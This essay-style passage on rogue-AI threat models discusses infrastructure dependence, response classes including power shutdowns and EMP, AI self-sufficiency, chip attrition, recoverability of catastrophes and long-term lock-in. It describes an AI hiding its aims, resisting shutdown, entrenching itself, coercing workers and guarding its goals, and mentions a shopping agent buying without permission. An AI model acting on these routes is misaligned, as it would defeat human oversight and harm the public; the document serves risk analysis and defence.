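In a hypothetical example, replacing the AI takes 30 days, each day without it now costs $2 billion, dependence grows by 50 percent a year, and society would pay up to $300 billion to be rid of it.

| Preparation | Price of removal now | Years until the price is too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | 4.0 |
| Backups that last 10 days | $40 billion | 5.0 |
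| Manual operation that halves the daily harm | $30 billion | 5.7 |
| Both | $20 billion | 6.7 |
| Both, and dependence grows by only 10 percent a year | $20 billion | 28 |

If dependence on AI keeps growing quickly, backups and manual operation together delay the threshold by less than three years, while slowing that growth delays it by two decades. If a country builds up emergency supplies but hands more of its infrastructure to AI each year, its people may feel safer for a while even as it approaches the threshold.

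A price in dollars is too simple a measure, because a long blackout kills people and a government may refuse to accept those deaths at any price. Dependence also doesn't grow smoothly, and it could jump in the year the last manual control room closes.

### Capability, entrenchment and three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents with a hostile AI on a grid by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself.

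| | Shallow entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | A system that has only just escaped and still depends on machines investigators can identify | A sophisticated system that resists control, has prepared for containment and may hold money or physical assets |
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | A swarm of replicating agents across cloud servers and home devices |

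In this grid he calls only the top-right system "rogue AI", though elsewhere he uses the term for hostile systems more generally. His "entrenchment" also covers more than dependence. Nobody depends on the copies in a swarm, and deleting any one of them is harmless, but they are so widespread that defenders may have to disrupt systems people do depend on to reach them all.

A second grid covers accidents and replaces capability with how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems are linked. In slow capture, AI systems are deeply entrenched but events unfold slowly. If deeply entrenched systems also react to each other quickly, they may start to coordinate in ways that look hostile, although none of them planned it. A fast chain of failures among AI systems that are not yet entrenched resembles a stock market flash crash. The mildest case is a partial failure with a straightforward fix.

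Gruetzemacher defines three classes of response by how much infrastructure defenders have to disrupt. Class 0 is limited to a single data centre and covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. He expects the disruption needed to rise sharply after that, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three.

Class 1 shuts down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, cuts network connections and disables autonomous robots. It works only if the AI depends on machines that the authorities can find and control. He warns that a sophisticated AI may have moved to home devices and other equipment outside the authorities' reach.

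Class 2 shuts down power and production. He thinks the disruption to medicine, food and water would probably affect billions of people, so he reserves Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. It would need the highest political authorisation and very strong evidence of a real threat, which he concedes may be hard to get quickly. In each class, defenders keep the measures in place until they confirm that the AI is no longer a threat.

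To choose between the classes, Gruetzemacher suggests that a response becomes justified when the incident does roughly as much harm as the response would. That works for accidents whose damage is visible as it happens, but it works badly for a hidden intruder if defenders count only the harm so far. Volt Typhoon had done almost nothing after five years in some American networks, so a rule based on past damage would never have triggered a response. Defenders have to estimate what the AI could do later, and that estimate is far easier to dispute than damage it has already done.

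Slow capture also fits poorly. Dependence that builds over ten years would probably never trip the automatic circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents. If it did, the breaker would cut people off from services they can no longer do without. The most useful remedies, such as limits on how much of the grid one AI may run, would have to come years earlier.

### Three last resorts

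*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options for a rogue AI that has spread around the world and is an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers only options that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. This excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would need long negotiations with other countries.

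The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, where each one would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well it would work, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without doing it. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and large computing centres may be among the better protected buildings. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, would take

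$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

detonations, spaced out in time because the atmosphere has to recover between them.

A pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the computers. That could still hurt the AI, but it would also hurt people, who would need power and communications to fight whatever was left of it. The attack would look like the start of a nuclear war to any nuclear-armed country underneath. Vermeer also points out that defenders who know where the AI is running have less destructive options, such as switching off the power there. So the pulse is most tempting when they don't know where the AI is, which is also when they would need the most weapons.

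Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and it would slow an AI that relies on the network to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. One is for the largest network operators to stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Another is to shut down the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This would be easier for the government, since nine of the twelve organisations that run the directory's top level are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But many networks keep their own copy of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses instead.

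The third way is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. A few of these buildings carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so defenders could slow the internet severely without reaching all of them. But there are more than a thousand such buildings and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer concludes that a complete physical shutdown is impossible on any useful timescale.

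All three methods only contain the AI. Defenders would still have to find and delete its copies, including dormant ones, and organise the search without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised programs. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. They would have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them. A built-in off switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the AI might find and use it first.

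Vermeer's other proposal is a program that hunts down and deletes rogue copies. People might be unable to control it if it had enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI. Its one advantage is that defenders could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks tools like these are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

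He suggests combining the options, for example by sending in the hunting programs before restricting the internet, since they spread over the network and can't reach the AI's copies once the network is down. He concludes that the existing technical tools may not be effective, and that measures governments have already agreed and planned together are more promising than anything one country could improvise. That makes prevention much more important.

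These verdicts apply to the emergency Vermeer assumes, in which an AI has already spread across the world, has a strong hold on important systems and can keep going without human maintainers. Defenders would have better options against an AI that lacked any one of these advantages. His paper is therefore evidence that deep entrenchment leaves few good options, but it offers little evidence about how quickly an AI could become that entrenched.

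### When the response does the lasting damage

A government that shuts down power to stop an AI causes some harm that restoring power can't reverse. Patients who depend on electrical equipment may die within hours. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital systems across a region or wider area for even a few days could cause severe shortages, because modern supply chains rely on them to direct goods. He notes that gas supplies would be a particular weakness in cold places in midwinter.

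The harm grows with each day that defenders keep the power off to make sure the AI is gone. This puts pressure on them to restore power too early, which gives surviving copies another chance. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery that restored the infrastructure would still be inadequate if it concentrated power in a few hands or closed off humanity's future choices. Using an electromagnetic pulse against the AI could be worse than the incident itself if it provoked nuclear retaliation.

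A drastic response can therefore itself be a point of no return. Defenders have to weigh the chance that the AI will do irreversible harm against the near certainty that the shutdown will, and also consider that the alarm might be false.

Manual controls and backups make that comparison easier. Backups reduce the number of days people spend without service, and staff who can run a water plant by hand reduce the harm on the remaining days. Gruetzemacher also wants every large power system to have a physical shutdown that no one can bypass over a network, and a restart that requires two authorised people to identify themselves in person. The shutdown lets defenders cut the power even if the AI controls the software. The restart rule makes it harder for the AI to turn the power back on by deceiving one operator.

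Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to begin, because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Stores of food and medicine would be useful in many other disasters, so a government could have reason to pay for them even if it doesn't believe in rogue AI. He adds that preparation might deter an AI from trying to take control by making the threat of a shutdown more credible. That depends on the AI weighing its chances roughly as a cautious person would, which nobody can guarantee.

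Participants in a RAND exercise reached similar conclusions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which players acted as senior officials advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players stressed the need for tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. In the scenario, AI controls water and power systems, so the officials have to deal with the consequences of removing it during the attack.

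Some researchers hope to keep a superintelligent AI out of infrastructure altogether. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND work that would base safeguards, such as strong cryptography, on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. An attacker would then have to rely on methods more likely to fail or expose it, such as persuading people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about this kind of proposal, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop one that was obeying a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power, which making the AI obedient would not do.

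Control is hardest to regain where people have deliberately given it to the AI. Cryptography can keep an intruder out of a power station, but it can't help an operator who has given the AI the keys and no longer has staff who could run the station without it. Manual controls also become less usable as equipment changes and experienced workers leave. A utility can test its manual controls by running on them for one day a year, in mild weather, while the AI is still there to take over if something goes wrong.

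## An AI that no longer needs people to keep it running

The latest and strictest candidate for the point of no return is the day an AI no longer needs people to keep it running. People may come to rely on an AI to balance the grid, but the AI relies on people to staff power stations, replace broken machines and make new chips. As long as it does, an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy itself, and people could in principle stop it by stopping work.

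In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR defines this threshold with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots it already has. Her definition requires robots and factories as well as intelligence. An AI might know how to run every power station in the world, but if people still did the repairs and there were few robots, it could struggle to build enough robots before the power went off.

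An AI that earns money can still depend on people to keep it running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the prospect of AI systems that pay for their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent would still buy its electricity and computing from companies whose staff could stop supplying it.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it could keep operating without human support, because extinction would require follow-up actions after society had started to collapse. In Scientific American, Vermeer listed this as one of four requirements, all of which the AI would have to meet. It would also have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing.

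The prospect of its own shutdown would restrain only an AI that wants to survive. An AI that wanted to end industrial pollution for good, for example, might accept being shut down to achieve that. By RAND's reasoning, it would probably stop working before it had killed everyone, but it could still kill a great many people.

### What would fail first

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power. He argues that an AI needs all five to function at global scale, though some may be enough to survive in one region. He made the list to help defenders decide what to shut down, but it also covers what an AI would have to maintain if people were gone.

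Without people, power would probably fail first. Operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and many plants need regular deliveries of fuel. Guesses in online debates about how long a grid would last range from days to months, and nobody has tested them. Solar panels can work for decades, so an AI with its own panels and batteries could outlast the grid, though probably with much less power than before.

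Data centres need frequent attention, but an AI could provide some of it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, over 855 days. Its GPU machines were available 99.5 percent of the time, or all but about seven minutes a day. Engineers had to clear many errors by resetting GPUs or restarting whole machines. One machine was out of use for 23 hours, and a memory error elsewhere lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. An AI could watch for errors and restart most machines remotely, but it would need people or robots to replace parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters fails each month and that many failures require repair by the supplier.

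A sealed data centre might last longer. Microsoft left one on the seabed off the Orkney Islands for two years with nobody inside. Eight of its 855 servers failed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that this failure rate was one-eighth that of a comparison group on land. The project's leader, Ben Cutler, attributes the difference to the absence of people. If he is right, maintenance staff cause some server failures. But the capsule still needed outside power, and its servers did not use modern AI chips, which run much hotter.

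Networks would fail in patches as cables broke and switches wore out. An AI in one data centre could keep running without the outside network, but it would lose contact with its other copies and with any distant mines or factories it controlled. Repairing the network would be awkward for machines because it involves climbing poles and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect fibres.

That example comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated self-sufficiency with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the two agree that manufacturers already make humanoid robots (thousands or tens of thousands, by Cotra's count) but that the robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. Lee thinks it is also the hands, which lack a human's sense of touch, and the cost of upkeep. A robot whose elbow motor wears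 out after a week has to go back to the factory, and an AI without people would have to run that factory too.

Production is the hardest need to meet. To make chips, an AI would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into them with some of the most complicated machines in the world. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of workers who know which settings a particular machine needs.

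Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. An AI could also settle for slower chips that are easier to make, since it wouldn't have to compete on price.

### A stock of chips with no replacements

Until it could make chips, an AI would have to live off the ones that already exist. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs gives a rough idea of how fast they would fail. Over 54 days, GPU failures interrupted the work 148 times and GPU memory failures another 72 times. If every interruption meant a dead chip, the yearly failure rate would be

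$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx 9\%,$$

which matches the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. If a constant share $\lambda$ of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, a stock of $N_0$ chips shrinks to

$$N(t) = N_0(1-\lambda)^t.$$

A stock of a million chips that shrank by 9 percent a year would fall to 910,000 after one year and to 500,000 after a little over seven.

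That rate is probably too high for young chips, because a reset clears many of the errors that interrupt work. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites data from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived for three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of those in the coolest positions still worked, compared with just over 60 percent in the warmest. These six-year figures imply annual losses of under 2 percent in the coolest positions and about 8 percent in the warmest.

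According to Goedecke, the popular claim that GPUs last at most three years comes from one anonymous source. Companies may also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't buy new chips wouldn't have that reason to retire old ones.

The table starts with a million chips and applies four rates of loss. The last column gives the time until 10,000 chips are left. That minimum is arbitrary, and would run about 60 copies of a model that needs 160 chips per copy.

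| Basis for the rate | Yearly loss | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years | Years until 10,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's coolest GPUs | 2% | 941,000 | 817,000 | 228 |
| Meta, if every interruption killed a chip | 9% | 754,000 | 389,000 | 49 |
| IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 22% | 483,000 | 89,000 | 19 |
| IBM's higher figure, with no repairs | 46% | 158,000 | 2,100 | 7.5 |

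The 228-year figure is too long, because old chips fail faster than new ones, as Titan's record suggests. IBM's rates, however, are too pessimistic for an AI that could repair some of its hardware or take parts from dead machines. An AI that could power all these chips would probably have one to several decades to rebuild a chip industry, which is about as long as Lee thinks people would need.

An AI might therefore survive without people before it meets Cotra's definition. It would need a lasting power supply, some working robots, and enough spare chips to keep going while it built the rest of what it needed. The grid would fail long before the chips did, so having its own power supply matters more to it than having a chip factory.

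### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. These are personal judgements, and the two disagree mostly about how fast machines spread through the physical world.

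Lee expects that once someone has a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. He has already seen other robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will need years to build enough of them.

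Cotra expects the industry that makes AI to automate faster than the rest of the economy. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anyone who could automate a chip factory would have eager customers. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities.

Lee's best counterargument is that companies have little financial reason to automate the last few percent of a job. A company usually does best with a specialised robot that does 95 to 99 percent of the work and a person who does the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine. Commercial automation could therefore bring AI very close to self-sufficiency and then stall for a long time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the leftover tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation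 and essay writing at around the same time.

An AI might also become self-sufficient without factories. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. The AI would then not need any of the five kinds of infrastructure in their present form. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

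Lee and Cotra largely agree on what evidence would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with clumsy hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would move her dates for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

### Whether the threshold comes too late

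An AI could take control long before it could operate without people. Cotra herself writes that AIs might plausibly rule the world while people still do key physical tasks. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing workers who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

People's leverage over an AI depends partly on how many of them it needs to keep running. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees. If the number is 20 million, an AI would need about one in every 400 people alive. If automation cut the number to 10,000, the AI would need only one in 820,000, whether coerced or willing. Lee doubts the number could fall that far without humanoid robots, because the workers have to be in the right places. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in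 Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

The large number of workers an AI depends on helps only if they use their leverage, and most would have no obvious reason to. Miners, electricians and chip workers already sustain AI by going to work. If a rogue AI gained control of the companies that pay them, many might never know. To use their leverage, those who did know would have to shut down the power stations that heat their own homes, which is close to Gruetzemacher's most drastic response. An AI with its own power supply and a stock of chips could also hold out much longer than people can live without electricity.

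*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI intent on preserving itself would have reason to stop depending on people, so that nobody could switch it off later. If it were weaker than people, it would have reason to hide that aim. During the years when it still needed workers, it could therefore build the machines that would replace them, possibly with their help.

Self-sufficiency would be the right point of no return if workers discovered what they were supporting, enough of them refused at once, and the AI ran out of power before they gave up. If any of these conditions fails, people lose control earlier. The first two are doubtful even today, so the threshold is more useful for judging when an AI could kill everyone and keep running than for judging when people could no longer regain control.

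Defenders could try to keep AI dependent on people. Gruetzemacher proposes cryptographic authorisation for robots, which would need regular renewal from a system that people control. People would then keep leverage over AI even if robots did all the work. However, the safeguard wouldn't apply to robots that an AI built for itself, and the people who issued the authorisations would become obvious targets for persuasion or threats.

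The estimate of tens of millions is a guess, so people's current leverage is hard to judge. Cotra wants someone to map every stage of AI production, count the people each stage still needs, and track how the total shrinks. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people can be replaced.

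## Which harms can never be undone

Crossing any of the five thresholds causes some irreversible loss, but people use "unrecoverable" in different senses. A loss can be permanent for the victims, as every death is. It can last for generations in a society, as when a country loses its institutions or the skills of its workforce. It can also be permanent for humanity, so that no later generation anywhere could make up for it.

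*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The deaths were irreversible, and many of the societies never regained their former size or independence. Humanity as a whole carried on, and descendants of the survivors are alive today. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether there was a recovery.

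People arguing about the point of no return often confuse one kind of loss with another. Nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen or be sure of deleting every hidden copy of an AI, but neither loss by itself means that people could never regain control. The same mistake can make a danger look smaller, as when someone argues that killing everyone is hard and concludes that people would remain in charge. Kokotajlo's date marks when people lose their influence over the outcome, which could happen before anything else is lost.

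### Extinction, collapse and lock-in

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for a loss from which humanity can never recover. Nick Bostrom defines existential risks as those that threaten the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He explicitly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if people could eventually emerge from them.

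Ord divides these catastrophes into three kinds according to what becomes permanent. In extinction, no humans remain. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. A rogue AI could cause any of these, but only the dystopia requires no mass death. People living in it might have food, homes and jobs but no way to choose a better future.

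Recovery from a rogue AI requires people to regain control, however pleasant life under the AI is. This is stricter than Bostrom's condition, because his word "desirable" leaves room for the view that a comfortable life under an AI isn't a catastrophe.

Writers also disagree about which losses deserve the most attention. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be morally much worse than the deaths of even 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites this argument as a reason to study whether survivors could rebuild. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving genocide out of his account. People who commit genocide try to permanently remove some ways of being human, which arguably limits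 humanity's potential.

That objection is a good reason not to treat every harm short of extinction as temporary. If a government regained control from an AI after a whole people had died, humanity would not have passed the point of no return, but it would have lost that people permanently.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered three cases to study whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as the near-total failure of systems such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, worldwide and for more than six months.

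| Share of people who die | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

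The last case leaves about as many survivors as the single pathogen in Vermeer's calculation does. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

She expects survivors of the first case to live on leftover food and supplies for one to ten years, which she calls the grace period, and enough of them to learn to farm, hunt or fish before it ends. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. She estimates that 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, could be enough to repopulate the Earth. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

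Her own counterexamples are expeditions that died out in places where local people were thriving. The more than 100 explorers of the Franklin Expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Survivors of a collapse might face the same problem if few of them knew how to live off the land.

Much of her optimism comes from the number of separate groups. If there are $n$ groups and each has an independent chance $p$ of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

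$$P(\text{extinction}) = p^n.$$

Suppose that eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has an independent 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then only about one in 3,000. If the survivors instead live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45 percent.

Rodriguez warns that the calculation underestimates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. A drought in one valley doesn't affect a distant island, but a rogue AI that was still running could search for survivors everywhere. If it had a 10 percent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent, no matter how many groups there were. Her cases describe survivors of a disaster with no enemy still trying to kill them.

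Her evidence is also thin in places. She spent five to ten hours researching whether people could survive the first years without key systems, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She left out indirect routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. Since collapse could make both more likely, her low probabilities don't mean a collapse is safe in the long run.

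In a later draft, Rodriguez asked whether survivors who had lost both industry and farming would regain today's level of technology. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so she expects people to reinvent it if the climate allows. The industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about whether it needed a rare combination of conditions. The survivors would have fewer easily reached natural resources than their ancestors, but they would have books, tools, scrap metal and engines to copy.

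Her best guess for the time needed is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000. She then compares these times with the risk of natural extinction, using an estimate of at most one in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If recovery takes $T$ years and the yearly risk is $r$, the chance of surviving long enough is about

$$e^{-rT}.$$

A 100-year recovery gives 99.99 percent. Rodriguez puts the lower end at 97 percent, though 33,000 years would give 96.

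The least reliable number in this calculation is $r$, the yearly chance of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review includes a warning that the historical estimate ignores how natural threats would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. A hostile AI would make the estimate useless. If it gave survivors a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, they would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a quick recovery of 100 years, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years.

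Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. Her work is still a reasonable argument against assuming that a collapse would last forever, but it is not evidence that people would recover from a rogue AI, because rebuilding factories does little to restore human control if the AI owns them.

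### Twelve scenarios measured in dollars

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to sort AI disasters by how bad they would be and how hard they would be to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate its economic cost. Of those 12, four ended in human extinction, two involved disrupted infrastructure and two involved engineered pandemics. The others were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

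They scored each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. Economic cost stood in for both. They converted the cost $C$ in dollars to a score from 0 to 100 with

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} C}{\log_{10}(5.5\times 10^{14})},$$

where $5.5\times 10^{14}$ dollars, or $550 trillion, is the top of the scale. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion and so scores 71.

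From the results, Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily stop, with losses below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible damage, which nobody can ever contain | 4 |

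The $1.4 billion threshold is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national risks. One cited example of a deviation is an OpenAI shopping agent that bought something without permission after its user asked it only to find the cheapest option.

Only strict loss of control is permanent, because no future action could let society recover from it. In one scenario of bounded loss, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow severely. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists and recovery is slow. This loss of control is bounded because people can regain control, even though some patients would presumably have died.

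Stix and colleagues' definition of persistence makes it easy to miss that a harm can be stopped without being undone. They compare stopping a harm to interrupting a line of falling dominoes, which leaves the fallen ones down. A contained disaster can therefore include losses that last for generations.

The graph also can't show whether severity and persistence differ, because the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both, which puts every scenario on a diagonal line. A terrible disaster that lasts a week and a mild form of control that lasts a million years would both belong far from that line. The researchers acknowledge that the two measures aren't always equivalent, but believe they nearly are for these 12 scenarios.

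The logarithmic scale also makes large differences in harm look small. A $5.5 trillion disaster scores 86, which looks close to extinction, although it costs a hundredth as much. Money also can't measure the difference between extinction and a disaster that some people survive.

The most serious omission is disempowerment, in which people survive but lose the ability to shape their future. Stix and colleagues left it out because it was too uncertain for their method. If an AI ran the economy well, its rule might bring a net gain in dollars and still be impossible to end. The study's finding that most concrete scenarios are bounded applies only to scenarios written in enough detail to price, so it doesn't show that most real losses of control would be recoverable.

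### When the means of extinction stop mattering

An organisation that works on existential risk argued that RAND's study of extinction had chosen the wrong threshold by asking whether an AI could kill everyone with pathogens, nuclear weapons or climate change. The organisation focused on disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control of the world. It argued that an AI could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. For example, the AI could order some people to kill others with simple weapons, as governments have done in many genocides, or slowly make the Earth unlivable.

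The organisation also objected to RAND's list of methods, since a more intelligent AI might think of others. It disputed that a pathogen attack would need capable robots, because an AI could hire or deceive people instead. It noted that RAND treated two nuclear dangers as serious: AI deceiving officials who can order a launch, and AI gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND had judged only that a single nuclear winter would be unlikely to kill everyone.

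RAND's defenders can answer that its researchers deliberately chose a narrow question, and that critics should describe a specific plan that would work. The organisation admitted that its account was speculative and that calculations could do little to confirm or refute it. But its main point doesn't depend on predicting the plan. If control is lost permanently, the number of people who survive the first attack is very weak evidence of whether humanity survives in the end.

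Speed still matters to the people alive at the time, who would rather die in 60 years than next month. It also matters to everyone else if the loss might not be permanent, because a slower extinction leaves more time to regain control. So the reply depends on the loss being permanent, but the loss in its main historical example was temporary. The Netherlands surrendered after few deaths, and Allied armies drove the occupiers out five years later.

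### Why human rulers have lost power

Every human empire has eventually fallen or given up most of its territory, so anyone who claims that an AI's rule would be permanent has to explain why it would last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, could keep institutions and their goals stable for millions of years. They examine past causes of instability, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favoured new values.

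Foreign intervention ended the occupation of the Netherlands, but if an AI controlled the whole world, no foreign power would be left to intervene. If it controlled only some countries, the others could still intervene, which is a reason to treat a regional loss of control as recoverable. But nuclear weapons could make intervention too dangerous, as they already do between human governments.

Death has ended the rule of many dictators, although it doesn't always end their regimes. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, despite the deaths of two leaders. An AI doesn't age, and copies could replace any that failed. It could also protect its stored goals from accidental changes by keeping several copies and regularly comparing them. Suppose that each of three copies has a 1 percent chance of an error between checks, and that the AI restores whatever version at least two agree on. Both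 of the copies that make up a majority would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about one in 3,000. With nine copies it is roughly one in 80 million. The errors also have to match before the AI would restore a wrong version, so these chances are too high if anything.

This protects a file, but an AI's goals may not be stored in a separate file. If they are mixed up with everything else it has learned, the AI might change them as it learns about new situations. If it refused to learn, it might fail to handle a crisis its original version had not foreseen. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He still thinks a society could stay stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital.

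Rebellion is the remaining hope for people living under an AI. Human rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and in the past soldiers have refused to fire on crowds and officials have changed sides. A self-sufficient AI wouldn't need anyone's obedience. It might also watch everyone closely enough to stop a rebellion before it began. People might find allies in other AI systems, but empires have often fallen to other empires, and an AI that overthrew the first one might likewise not hand power back to people.

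A loss of control is permanent only if the chance of reversing it shrinks fast enough. Suppose that people have a 1 percent chance each year of regaining control. They have even odds of doing so within 69 years, and if the chance never falls, they will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the chance instead starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the probability that they ever succeed is

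$$1-\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.01}{2^k}\right)^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

Both cases look the same in the first year, but they differ in whether the AI uses its time in power to remove the ways people might regain control. Defenders who have already lost control therefore have good reason to protect whatever would make a later attempt possible, such as independent countries, records of how to run essential systems by hand, and places the AI can't watch.

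### What each threshold leaves recoverable

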